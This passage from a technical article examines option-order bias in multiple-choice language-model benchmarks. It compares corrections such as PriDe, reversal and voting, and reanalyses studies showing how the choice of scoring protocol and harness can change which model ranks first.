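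High accuracy limits the number of flips. A model that averages 98.8% over all five rotations of the LSAT options can flip on at most 6% of the questions. With two orders, each changed result requires an error in one of them. GPT-5 made about 25 errors in the two runs combined, so at most about 25 of its results could have changed, and five did.

Strong models look more consistent overall than they are on the questions they get wrong. DeepSeek-R1 made far fewer errors than the distilled 7B model (51 versus 890), but its errors were no more repeatable. About half of them occurred in only one of the two option orders, compared with about a third of the 7B model's.

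The models may have seen these LSAT questions in training, since the questions were published before the models' training cutoffs. A model that remembered the wording of an answer could recognize it in any position. Ku also tested the models on 77 questions from an April 2025 test, given after all eight models' cutoffs. Shuffling changed at most four results for each of the six stronger models, though 77 questions are too few to detect a modest effect.

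Ku also switched off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy on the larger set by 3.4 and 2.5 points, respectively. This comparison used the original option order, so it doesn't show whether thinking made their answers less dependent on order.

### Reordering compared with asking again

When a model's answers vary from run to run, some will change after a shuffle for reasons unrelated to the order. Ku asked each question five times, which allows a rough estimate of how many. The distilled 7B model gave the same answer all five times on only 35.3% of the questions. On each of the other questions, at least four of the ten possible pairs of answers differed, so at least 26% of pairs differed across the whole test. Shuffling changed 29.7% of this model's results. The comparison is inexact because a changed answer isn't always a changed result, but ordinary variation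 could explain most of the effect. For QwQ-32B, at least 4.4% of pairs differed, and shuffling changed 6.2% of results.

Ok and colleagues tested three OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.2 on 535 MMLU questions from five subjects. They asked for a one-letter reply to each question in all four rotations of the answer options, and sent the original order a second time.

| Model | Flip rate over four orders | Same order twice: answers that differ | Two different orders: answers that differ |
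|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The flip rate is higher than the other two figures partly because four answers have more chances to differ than two. For gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-5.6-terra, changing the order had about the same effect as asking again in the same order. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answer significantly more often when the order changed, by about 4 percentage points.

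gpt-6-luna's flip rate of 34.2% overstates the effect of option order, because much of it is random variation, although the data can't show exactly how much. The model also had no detectable favourite letter. The standard deviation of its letter shares was 0.4 percentage points, so its many changed answers were spread almost evenly over A, B, C and D. Its accuracy could still be lower than the other models', because a model with that flip rate can average at most 91.5% on a four-option test.

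These results come from a small number of questions on an easy benchmark, so they don't rule out larger order effects on a harder one such as GPQA Diamond, where even a new model may be less confident in its answers.

### Choices without a correct answer

High accuracy limits how often a model can change its answer when options are reordered, but only if one of the options is correct. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The better choice depends on how much risk the investor accepts.

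Buchanan and Foster found that the models ranked the investments fairly consistently and avoided those that were clearly worse. Moving an option to another position could change how strongly a model preferred it, but this changed the model's choice only when two options were almost equally attractive. The researchers required each model to choose with a single token, so their experiment doesn't test whether reasoning first would make the model's preferences more stable.

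## What do corrections for option-order bias fix, and what do they leave?

An evaluator can try to remove an order effect from the results without changing the model. In prior correction, the evaluator estimates how strongly the model favours each letter and divides that preference out of the letter probabilities. In aggregation, the evaluator asks each question with the options in several orders and combines the answers. Both methods can cut the placement range roughly in half, but they affect individual answers very differently.

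### Dividing out a letter preference

PriDe, the best-known prior correction, comes from Zheng and colleagues. They treat the probability of a letter as the product of the model's preference for that letter and its belief in the option that stands there. For a question $q$ with its options in order $I$,

$$P(d_i \mid q, I) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{letter}}(d_i \mid q)\,P_{\text{content}}(o_{I(i)} \mid q),$$

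where $d_i$ is the $i$-th letter, $o_{I(i)}$ is the option at that letter, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This assumes that the order of the options doesn't change how much the model favors an option for its content or how much it favors each letter. Since A is always first, the letter factor includes both token bias and position bias, and the evaluator doesn't have to separate them.

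The evaluator first runs a small sample of questions, typically 5% of the test, in all $n$ rotations of their $n$ options. For each of these questions, the average log-probability of a letter over the rotations is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_I \log P(d_i \mid q, I) = \log P_{\text{letter}}(d_i \mid q) + \text{constant}.$$

Each option appears once at every letter, so the model's beliefs about the options add the same amount to each letter's average, and the averages differ only because of its letter preference. Estimating that preference doesn't require an answer key.

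In a two-option version of the earlier example, the model triples the probability of whichever option is at A. Apart from this bias, it gives heat twice the probability of light.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Heat at A, light at B | 0.857 | 0.143 |
| Light at A, heat at B | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Geometric mean of the two rows | 0.717 | 0.239 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last row recovers the three-to-one preference for A. The evaluator averages these estimates over the sample, asks every remaining question once in its normal order, and divides each letter's probability by the average estimate for that letter. If the model gives A 0.60 and B 0.40 on a new question, the results are 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for A and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for B, so the recorded answer changes from A to B.

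This last step assumes that the average preference also applies to the new question. Suppose the model has no letter preference on that question and gives one option a probability of 0.70 in either position. When that option is at A, the corrected scores are 0.93 for A and 1.20 for B, so it loses. When it is at B, it wins easily. The correction has made the answer depend on the order, although the model would otherwise have chosen the same option in both orders.

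Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated preference was stable whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions. An estimate from one group of MMLU subjects also worked reasonably well on other groups and on ARC, although accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two.

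PriDe needs the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters. GPT-3.5 didn't provide them, so Zheng and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers. A correction that takes almost no extra computation on an open model can therefore require many extra samples on a closed one.

### Combining answers from several orders

Aggregation combines a model's answers across different option orders, without estimating the model's preference for particular letters. If each option appears the same number of times at every letter, a constant advantage for A helps all the options equally. The most thorough version uses every possible order, but the number of orders rises very quickly with the number of options, so evaluators normally use rotations or just one order and its reverse.

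| Method | Runs per question, 4 options | Runs per question, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 1 | 1 |
| PriDe, with 5% of questions rotated | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 2 |
| All rotations | 4 | 10 |
| All orders | 24 | 3,628,800 |

The evaluator can combine the answers by majority vote, which requires only the written letters, or by averaging each option's probabilities. A vote on the radiator question would have tied, because Phi-3-mini chose A in all four rotations, so each option got one vote. Averaging picks "heat", the only option that kept a substantial share of the probability when it wasn't at A.

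Either way of combining all the rotations gives the same result whichever rotation comes first, as long as ties aren't broken by position. The combined answer therefore has a flip rate of zero across those rotations, but it may still change in other orders. Ok and colleagues found that, among questions whose uncorrected answer stayed the same across the rotations, about one in ten had an answer that changed in another balanced set of four orders.

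When a question is asked with its options in one order and then in reverse, the usual method is to multiply each option's two probabilities and choose the option with the largest product. Suppose heat gets 0.60 at A and then 0.35 at D, while light gets 0.25 at B and then 0.45 at C. The reversed order alone would favour light, but the products are 0.21 for heat and 0.11 for light. A vote between the two orders would tie, so this two-order method works best with access to probabilities.

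### Which preferences reversal cancels

Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C. An option therefore gets the combined preference for its letter and that letter's mirror image. If $b_i$ is the amount that a preference for letter $i$ adds to the log-probability, an option shown first at letter $i$ and then at letter $K+1-i$ receives

$$b_i + b_{K+1-i}.$$

Summing cancels any bias that is equal and opposite on mirrored letters, but keeps any bias that is the same on both. The table shows half of each sum to keep the result on the original scale.

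| Preference | A, B, C, D before | A, B, C, D after |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline from A to D | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Alternating letters | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Outer letters over inner ones | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| A over the other three | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Reversal thus turns a preference for A alone into a weaker preference for both A and D. Ok and colleagues checked the theory by adding preferences of known shape to the models' stored scores on MMLU. Front-to-back and alternating preferences changed none of the combined answers, but almost all of the preference for outer letters remained. PriDe largely removed preferences of every shape they tried. On four-option tests, the part of the models' own preferences that remains after reversal had, on average, about half the standard deviation of the whole, so reversal only partly corrects a preference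 for one letter.

### The two corrections compared

Ok and colleagues applied both methods to up to 41 open models on ten benchmarks with four or ten options. They estimated the letter preferences from 5% of the questions and scored the methods on the other 95%. They also tried a simpler prior correction that divides by each letter's mean probability. Besides the placement range, they measured rank reversals, the share of model pairs on a benchmark whose accuracy order changed across the rotations.

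| Correction | Placement range (points) | Rank reversals | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in stable wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Mean letter probability | 8.2 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Order plus reverse | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order plus reverse | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Mean letter probability, then order plus reverse | 4.6 | 10.5% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

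The 1.4-point difference in placement range between PriDe and reversal is barely distinguishable from zero, and both methods lowered RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points. On these measures alone, PriDe appears to work as well as reversal with little more than half the computation.

Reversal lowered the flip rate far more than PriDe did. Under PriDe, 3.5% of all questions stopped flipping, but another 2.7% started, as in the invented case where the average preference didn't fit the question. Under reversal, 15.9% stopped and only 0.9% started. PriDe mainly changed which letters the model chose on unstable questions. Among questions that had flipped before the correction, the share of answers on the model's estimated favourite letter fell from 34.9% to 22.8%.

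The estimates capture at least part of each model's actual preference for certain letters. When Ok and colleagues assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters and divided by them, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points instead of rising by 0.5, and the remaining flips became more one-sided.

PriDe does not reduce rank reversals, possibly because a model's preference for one letter already largely cancels out in its accuracy on each rotation. The rotations start from the benchmark's own order, which spreads the correct answers over the letters. The changes that remain come from individual questions, and PriDe leaves most of those questions unstable. The placement range, by contrast, comes from arrangements with every correct answer at the same letter, where a favourite letter has the largest possible effect.

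Combining each option order with its reverse reduces flips, but about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping ended on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of those cases, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice across the rotations and their reverses, so combining the two orders mostly kept a mistake that the model already tended to make.

The 6.2-point rise in stable wrong answers is less serious than it looks beside the 2.8-point gain in accuracy. The flip rate fell by about 15 points, so stable correct answers must have risen by almost 9. Most of that rise doesn't appear in accuracy because, in a set of 100 questions, one that goes from right in three of the four rotations to right in all four adds only a quarter of a point. About 38% of the questions that became stably wrong had already been wrong in every rotation, with the model switching only between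 wrong options, so the correction lost no correct answers on them.

Using a prior correction before reversal gives the smallest placement range for slightly more than two runs per question. But it doesn't reduce rank reversals any further, and more than one in ten pairs of models still swap ranks.

### Reasoning, answering without the options, and scoring each option alone

Other methods change how the model reaches its answer. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) compared several of them on GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored the models' written answers to 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 per subject, and to the full ARC-Challenge test set. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, with the flip rate over four rotations in brackets where they measured it.

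| How the model answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 84.5% (22.5%) | 81.8% (20.3%) | 59.1% (54.7%) | 74.3% (31.2%) |
| Reasoning, then letter | 86.8% (21.2%) | 89.1% (13.1%) | 65.6% (53.2%) | 75.3% (33.8%) |
| Two-stage answer | 83.1% (16.5%) | 81.6% (12.6%) | 59.4% (49.4%) | 68.5% (31.8%) |
| Vote over rotations | 85.4% | 82.1% | 61.9% | 75.2% |
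| Reasoning and vote | 90.3% | 88.9% | 70.7% | 78.4% |
| Each option alone | 85.9% | 82.5% | 55.9% | 67.5% |

Reasoning still takes one request per question, though the responses are longer. It clearly reduced the flip rate only for GPT-4.1 mini. Llama changed its answer on more than half the questions with or without reasoning, but reasoning lowered its RStd from 5.6 to 0.8, so the changes no longer favoured the same letters. On ARC-Challenge, reasoning raised Claude's flip rate from 8.4% to 11.0%.

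Claude scored 2.3 points higher on MMLU with reasoning, probably mostly because the parser could read more of its responses. The parser found no readable answer in 35 responses without reasoning and in six with it, and these counted as wrong. Among the readable responses, accuracy was 87.2% with or without reasoning.

In the two-stage method, the model first answers in its own words without seeing the options. In a second request, it sees the options and picks the one that best matches its answer. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the flip rate by more than a third and left accuracy almost unchanged. For Qwen, accuracy fell by 5.8 points and the flip rate didn't improve. On ARC-Challenge, the method raised the flip rates of Qwen and Llama by about 6 points each. The Llama comparison is less reliable than the others because the two methods ran on different deployments of the model. When the free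 answer fits none of the options well, their order can again determine which one the model picks.

Hanna and Feng also replaced the second request with a program that compares the wording and meaning of the free answer with each option. Option order doesn't affect this comparison, so the flip rate was zero, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU dropped to 46.7%. The program wasn't the main cause of the drop, since accuracy with the same program was 83.4% when the model saw the options before writing its answer. Presumably the model then used the options' wording.

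Scoring each option alone also removes the order completely. The model sees the question with one proposed answer at a time and rates that answer from 0 to 100, so a four-option question takes four requests. Accuracy improved in only three of the eight model-benchmark combinations. One problem is that models tend to use round numbers, so two options often tie for the top score. On 18.8% of MMLU questions, whether Qwen was right depended on how the program broke a tie. Its accuracy was 67.5%, but it could have been anywhere from 59.6% to 78.3% with different tie-breaking.

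Options such as "all of the above" are a second problem, as they are in the cloze format. On the 78 MMLU questions with such an option, GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.8% when it rated each option alone and 75.6% when it saw the full list. The option was the correct answer to 41 of these questions, and in 37 of those it was option D. GPT-4.1 mini therefore seemed to do worse on questions whose answer was D, even though it never saw a letter. When Hanna and Feng excluded those 37 questions, its accuracy on questions whose answer was D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%.

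Voting over the rotations raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points over a single request for a letter, but took four times as many requests. For GPT-4.1 mini, a single request with reasoning was cheaper than the vote and much more accurate. Llama improved with both voting and reasoning, and scored highest when it reasoned in every rotation. All four models are fairly small, and some of the measured flips may be ordinary variation between requests.

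### Other labels, or none

If a model favours the letter A, one possible remedy is to use different labels. Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 on MMLU, where the usual letters gave an RStd of 5.5. Numerals lowered it to 3.8, but lower-case letters raised it to 6.8 and letters in brackets raised it to 8.1. Telling the model that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias raised it to 6.1. These changes are easy to make and can be applied to any model, but none of them reliably corrects the bias.

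Removing the option letters nearly eliminated GPT-3.5's bias, but Zheng and colleagues advise against it because accuracy usually fell when they scored the open models on the text of the options instead.

The 2026 *ABCD* protocol from Nowak and colleagues avoids option-text scoring. It puts the same dash before every option and asks the tested model for the full text of the option it chooses. A small embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, then matches the answer to an option. The protocol needs one response per question and no access to probabilities, and it adds about 3% to the computing time.

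Nowak and colleagues first tested it on NonsenseQA, 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary correct answer, so a model should score about 25%. They put the correct answer at the same letter in every test question and in all five worked examples. With ordinary labels, some models then scored above 95% by following the examples, and some, such as gpt-oss, referred to the examples' answers in their reasoning. When dashes replaced the letters and models answered with the option's full text, several fell close to 25%, but others still scored around 50%. The correct option was still always in the same position, so a model could follow the examples by choosing, say, the third option every time.

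On real questions, the protocol made accuracy vary less with the position of the correct answer for 12 of 13 models on CommonsenseQA and 11 of 13 on ARC. Nowak and colleagues report that the variance across their benchmarks fell to about a third of its original value on average, with only a small loss of accuracy. A standard deviation of 5 points would then fall to about 2.9, so a noticeable effect can remain. On every benchmark except GPQA, they moved the answers in the worked examples together with those in the test questions. This probably makes the original bias look larger than it would with a fixed, balanced set of examples.

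Matching by meaning also introduces a source of error. Two options that differ only in a number or a "not" may have very similar embeddings, so a slight paraphrase of the correct option could match the other.

### Placing the correct answers against the bias

SCOPE changes the test instead of the model's answers. The evaluator uses prompts without meaningful content to find which positions a model favours, then puts the correct answer where the model is least likely to choose it. According to Nowak and colleagues, SCOPE also keeps the correct answer away from wrong options with a similar meaning. It works with written answers and needs only one run per question after the initial prompts, but unlike PriDe and aggregation, it requires the evaluator to know the correct answers in advance.

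One correction moves correct answers to positions the model picks less often, so that it can't earn points through a lucky preference. A strict version, which put every correct answer in the model's least-preferred position, would overcorrect. Suppose a model that doesn't know the answers picks A, B, C and D 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. It would score 25% if the correct answers were spread evenly, but only 10% if they were all at D. An unbiased model that was also guessing would score 25% either way. Each model also gets its own arrangement of the test, so a difference between two models' scores partly reflects how the evaluator arranged the options for each.

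### Changing the model

The remaining methods require control of the model. Set-Based Prompting prevents the order of the options from affecting the output by changing the model's position encoding and its attention mask, which determines which tokens can influence which others. The evaluator needs the model's weights and has to modify the code that runs it. Hanna and Feng note that the method left accuracy essentially unchanged, usually within the range that reordering the options would produce. So eliminating order effects doesn't make the model better at answering the questions.

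Training can also make answers more consistent. Ok and colleagues describe a 2026 reinforcement-learning method that shows the model a question with its options in several orders and rewards answers that match the model's most frequent choice. This targets the flip rate directly, whereas PriDe mainly changes which options the answers flip to. The method rewards agreement equally when the most frequent choice is wrong, so it could entrench errors much as reversal does. Ok and colleagues also report that another group's fine-tuning for consistency reduced the bias on one measure but not on another.

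Ordinary post-training also has mixed effects. Ok and colleagues found that tuned models usually changed their answers less often than their base versions did. In some pairs, though, the tuned model's remaining changes favoured particular letters so much more strongly that the overall spread of letters became more uneven.

Training takes far more compute than a few extra runs per question. It also produces a different model, so an evaluator can't use it to correct the score of a model that someone else has released. A developer can use it to make a product less sensitive to the order of a list.

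## Can the choice of protocol decide which model ranks first?

In 2023, a change of scoring rule reversed the order of LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B. Even after correction for option order, more than one in ten pairs of models still swap places. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) presented the first systematic test of how such choices affect a whole ranking.

### Eleven models on MMLU

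They ran 11 open models on MMLU's 14,042 test questions with the EleutherAI harness. The starting point was letter scoring in the benchmark's own order, and they then changed one feature at a time. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so a ranking can differ from the original in at most 55 pairwise comparisons. These are the results without worked examples, counted from their published accuracies:

| Change | Pairs that swapped | Largest move, in places | First place | Lead, in points |
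|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | Yi-34B | 7.9 |
| Every correct answer at A | 15 | 10 | Llama-2-7B | 0.2 |
| Every correct answer at B | 13 | 8 | Yi-34B | 5.8 |
| Every correct answer at C | 13 | 5 | Yi-34B | 3.0 |
| Every correct answer at D | 4 | 2 | Yi-34B | 7.4 |
| Labels $, &, #, @ | 11 | 4 | Yi-34B | 7.6 |
| Rare characters as labels | 10 | 4 | Yi-34B | 4.4 |
| Cloze scoring | 13 | 5 | Yi-34B | 0.6 |
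| Option-text scoring with the options listed | 8 | 4 | Yi-34B | 4.4 |
| Options shuffled together with their letters | 3 | 2 | Yi-34B | 6.2 |
| "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" | 2 | 1 | Yi-34B | 8.2 |
| Subject name left out of the prompt | 1 | 1 | Yi-34B | 8.1 |

Alzahrani and colleagues report that models moved up to eight places in the ranking. Llama-2-7B-chat moved that far, from tenth to second, when every correct answer was in position B. Based on the accuracies they report, Llama-2-7B moved further, from last to first, when every correct answer was in position A.

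Neither arrangement is a fair test, since a model could score 100% by always choosing the same letter. Even so, some evaluation frameworks have put every correct answer to GPQA at A by default. Yi-34B stayed first under all the other changes in the table, although cloze scoring almost eliminated its lead.

On ARC-Challenge, changing the number of worked examples in the prompt, an ordinary choice, changed the winner. With cloze scoring, Yi-34B led Llama-2-70B by 4.3 points when the prompt had no examples, but Llama-2-70B led by 1.6 points, or 19 questions, when it had five.

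The rankings changed most in the middle, where the models were close together. Yi-6B and Llama-2-70B-chat, in third and fourth place, were about one question apart. Small samples made the rankings less stable. The researchers edited 300 questions from three subjects so that shuffling the options couldn't invalidate an answer. On this set, shuffling moved Yi-6B from third to ninth, but only five questions separated seventh from ninth.

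The number of places a model moves is a poor measure of how much its score changed. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark that isn't multiple choice, rewording the prompts moved some of the 15 models by up to seven places in the overall ranking. Yet the typical model's score varied by only 14% of the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and the strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones.

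### Hybrid scoring

Alzahrani and colleagues recommend replacing letter scoring with what they call hybrid scoring. This is option-text scoring, adjusted for length, with all the options listed in the prompt.

On MMLU, hybrid scoring lowered RStd for nine of the 11 models. For Llama-2-7B-chat, it fell from 16.1 to 3.5. On the 300-question sample, shuffling the options swapped 12 pairs of models in the ranking under letter scoring and six under hybrid scoring, so the rankings became more stable but still depended on option order.

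Under hybrid scoring, every model also scored 4 to 17 points lower on MMLU. Lower scores alone aren't a fault, but the drops were uneven enough to reverse the order of eight pairs of models. Hybrid scoring also brings back the need to choose how to adjust for answer length, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't completely robust.

### Ten orders on MMLU-Pro

The models in that study were small or old by the standards of 2025, and the harness read their probabilities. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), an evaluation framework from NVIDIA, had nine newer models write their answers instead. On MMLU-Pro, it put every correct answer at A, then every one at B, and so on through the ten letters. It also ran a fixed order with five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7, which shows how much accuracy varies when only the sampling changes.

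| Model | Accuracy over ten orders | Accuracy over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 70.5% to 75.3% | 72.6% to 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.7% to 69.9% | 65.6% to 67.1% |
| Mistral Large | 65.0% to 69.1% | 65.3% to 66.0% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 59.2% to 68.7% | 63.7% to 64.0% |

Reordering the answer options changed accuracy far more than sampling did. Nalbandyan and colleagues conclude that option order alone can make the two Llama models look nearly equal, at 70.5% and 69.5%, or far apart, at 75% and 63%.

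The first of these pairs combines the larger model's lowest score with roughly the smaller model's highest, and the second does the reverse. If the scores come from different orders, no single evaluation would have produced either pair. If both models gained 5 points when the correct answers were at C, for example, each would have a wide range, but the gap between them would stay the same. Llama-3.1-405B's lowest score is also above Llama-3.1-70B's highest, so none of the ten orders reversed their ranking.

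The ranges of the other three models overlap, so their ranking could depend on the option order. To find out, an evaluator would need to compare their scores separately for each option order.

One of the prompts required the models to reply with only a single letter. It lowered every model's score so sharply that the researchers left it out of their later analysis. When both were given this prompt, Llama-3.1-405B scored 69.5% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 54.8%, a gap of almost 15 points. This is about twice the gap between their average scores over all ten prompts. The instruction may have stopped the models from reasoning before they answered, which would have lowered the smaller model's score more.

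### Twelve models under 26 configurations

Parupudi (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, a single-author preprint from August: the choice of harness determines which model ranks first. The study covers 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion weights. Each model answered the same 3,679 questions, 1,000 each from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU and 679 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

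Four prompts asked for a written answer, and each appeared with six option orders, making 24 configurations. The other two used cloze scoring with the mean log-probability per token. The main ranking, which Parupudi calls the reference, came from lettered options in their original order and a prompt ending in "Answer with the letter only:".

Gemma4-31B came first on the reference ranking with 88.0%, but its scores ranged from 31% to 89% over the 26 configurations. Four models came first at least once:

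| How the prompt ends | Labels | First place | Winner's accuracy | Lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer with the letter only:" | A. | Gemma4-31B in all six orders | 87% to 89% | 158 to 206 |
| "The correct option is" | (A) | Gemma4-31B in all six | 81% to 82% | 187 to 240 |
| "Your choice:" | A) | Gemma4-31B in four, Qwen3-14B in two | 74% to 75% | 7 to 27 |
| "Answer (1-4):" | 1. | Qwen3-14B in all six | 60% to 63% | 91 to 292 |
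| "Answer:", cloze, question only | None | Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 1 |
| "Answer:", cloze, with "Question:" | None | Mixtral-8x7B | 61% | 3 |

Parupudi also measured how many questions models still get right when one feature varies and the others stay fixed. On average, the models got 75% of the questions right in the reference configuration. The share they got right every time was 60% across the six option orders, 40% across the four written-answer prompts, and 31% across the reference and two cloze configurations. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most and option order least.

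### Scoring and prompt change together

The cloze prompts in the appendix contain only the question, so switching from the reference to cloze scoring removes the list of options and also changes what the harness reads. Many capable models do much worse without the list, as Gu and colleagues found with Llama-3-70B on ARC-Challenge. The drop from 75% to 31% therefore can't be attributed to scoring alone.

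A question counts toward the 31% only if the model gets it right every time, so the model's lowest score in the set also limits that figure. Gemma4-31B's lowest score very probably comes from cloze scoring. With the options in their original order, it answered 41% of the questions correctly under all four written-answer prompts, so it scored at least 41% with each of them.

Mixtral-8x7B rose from eleventh place to first for the same reason. Its score fell only from 63% in the reference configuration to 61% in the configuration where it ranked first, while the scores of the models above it fell far more.

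Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a design that separates the two changes. They tested 18 open models on 2,399 questions in three ways, listing the options in every prompt. In the first test, the options had no letters and the harness scored their texts. The second added letters, but the harness still scored the texts. The third used the same lettered prompt, but the harness scored the letters. The second and third tests therefore differ only in what the harness scores. However, they didn't adjust for length, so comparing these two tests also includes the advantage of short options under a raw sum.

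Letter scoring made whether models answered correctly depend more on which option was correct. This can matter even when two models' totals are close. In the Open LLM Leaderboard's data, for example, two versions of Mistral-7B correctly answered 109 and 113 of 250 questions about humorous name edits. One was about 30 points better when the answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

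### Unread answers

For the written-answer prompts, Parupudi limited responses to eight tokens and marked any response without a readable label as wrong. Only the reference prompt tells the model to give nothing but a label, so with the others a model might begin with an explanation and run out of tokens before giving a label. The parser for letters also converts the response to capitals before reading it, so the article "a" can count as a choice of option A.

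The results with numbered options look suspicious. In the original order, Gemma4-31B scored 88.0% with letters but at most 60.2% with numbers. A model that can pick the right option from A to D should rarely fail to pick it from 1 to 4. Missing or misread answers seem more likely to explain much of the drop, though a preference for certain numbers could contribute. Parupudi's released data include the number of unread responses for each model and question, but the paper leaves separating them from wrong answers to future work.

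### Why the models tie on "stable" questions

In the preprint, Parupudi calls a question stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and fragile otherwise. He claims that neighbouring models in the ranking tie on the questions that are stable for both. On average, 95.7% of the gap between two neighbours came from questions that were fragile for at least one of them. Parupudi concludes that the harness produced the order of the ranking.

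For a typical pair of models, only 154 of the 3,679 questions were stable for both, so 95.8% were fragile. If the gap were spread evenly over all the questions, 95.8% of it would fall on fragile ones, almost exactly the reported share. Pooling the questions from all pairs, instead of averaging the pairs' percentages, gives a share of 99.7%, somewhat more than an even spread would produce.

The definition also removes most of the questions on which one model knows more than the other. A model that guesses will usually be right at least once in 26 attempts. With independent guesses among four options, the chance of being wrong every time is

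$$0.75^{26} \approx 0.0006.$$

A model that ignored the question and always answered A would never be stably wrong, because each option appears at A in at least one of the six orders. Every question would be classed as fragile instead.

Suppose one model knows the answers to 80% of the questions, another knows 60%, all of which the first also knows, and both guess on the rest. They would score about 85% and 70% in every configuration. On the questions they both answer stably, they would tie at nearly 100%, so essentially the whole gap would come from fragile questions. By Parupudi's definition, the harness would have manufactured this ranking, even though the first model scores higher under every harness.

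The results include a real case like this. Mixtral-8x7B was 8.2 points ahead of Llama-3.2-3B, and every question behind that gap was fragile, yet Mixtral stayed ahead in all 26 configurations. Counting reversals is more informative:

| Higher model | Lower model | Reference gap, in points | Configurations that reversed the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 1 |
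| Gemma4-31B | Llama-3.3-70B | 4.8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma4-E4B | 4.8 | 12 |
| Gemma4-12B | Qwen3-14B | 0.1 | 21 |

The three pairs of models with gaps of about 5 points had very different numbers of reversals, so the size of a gap in one configuration isn't enough to tell whether it will hold in another. The pair with only one reversal comes from a single model family. Related models may react to a prompt in similar ways, which would make the gap between them more stable.

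The same definition also affects a finding about shortened benchmarks. Parupudi found that the 100 questions that best separate strong models from weak ones were fragile for 96% of models, compared with 85% for all questions. This is partly expected, because a question can separate models only if some of them get it wrong, and wrong answers that come from guessing are usually fragile. The number of winners also rose from four to about five in random samples of 100 questions, where a few answers can decide first place.

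### What remains without cloze scoring

Leaving out the two cloze configurations removes two of the four winners, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They won by one and three questions, respectively, so each was effectively tied with the runner-up. Gemma4-31B wins 16 of the remaining 24 configurations, and Qwen3-14B wins the other eight.

With three of the four written-answer prompts, the same model ranked first in every option order. With the fourth, which ended in "Your choice:", the winner depended on the order, and the two leading models were never more than 27 questions (0.7 points) apart.

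Qwen3-14B's six clear wins all came from the prompt with numbered options. A leaderboard that used this prompt, the eight-token limit and this parser would have ranked it first by a comfortable margin. The choice of protocol can therefore decide which model ranks first, even without cloze scoring. It is unclear whether Qwen3-14B also chose the right option more often, because no one has separated the answers the parser couldn't read from the wrong ones.

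### When to trust a gap

A gap first has to be larger than chance would produce with a different sample of questions. The usual test for two models on the same questions is McNemar's, which Hanna and Feng used to compare answering methods and Ku to compare option orders. It ignores questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If $b$ questions were right only for the first model and $c$ only for the second, then approximately

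$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value above about 2 in either direction is conventionally significant.

Gemma4-31B led Llama-3.3-70B by 176 questions in the reference configuration. Together they made about 1,060 errors, so they differed on at most that many questions, and $z$ is at least 5.4. By contrast, a seven-question lead would be significant only if the models differed on no more than about a dozen questions. With many pairs, some differences will appear significant by chance, so Hanna and Feng also applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several comparisons.

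Failing this test doesn't show that two models are equally good, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference. To claim that two scores are practically the same, an evaluator needs an equivalence test such as Ku's, which checks whether the scores differ by no more than 2 percentage points.

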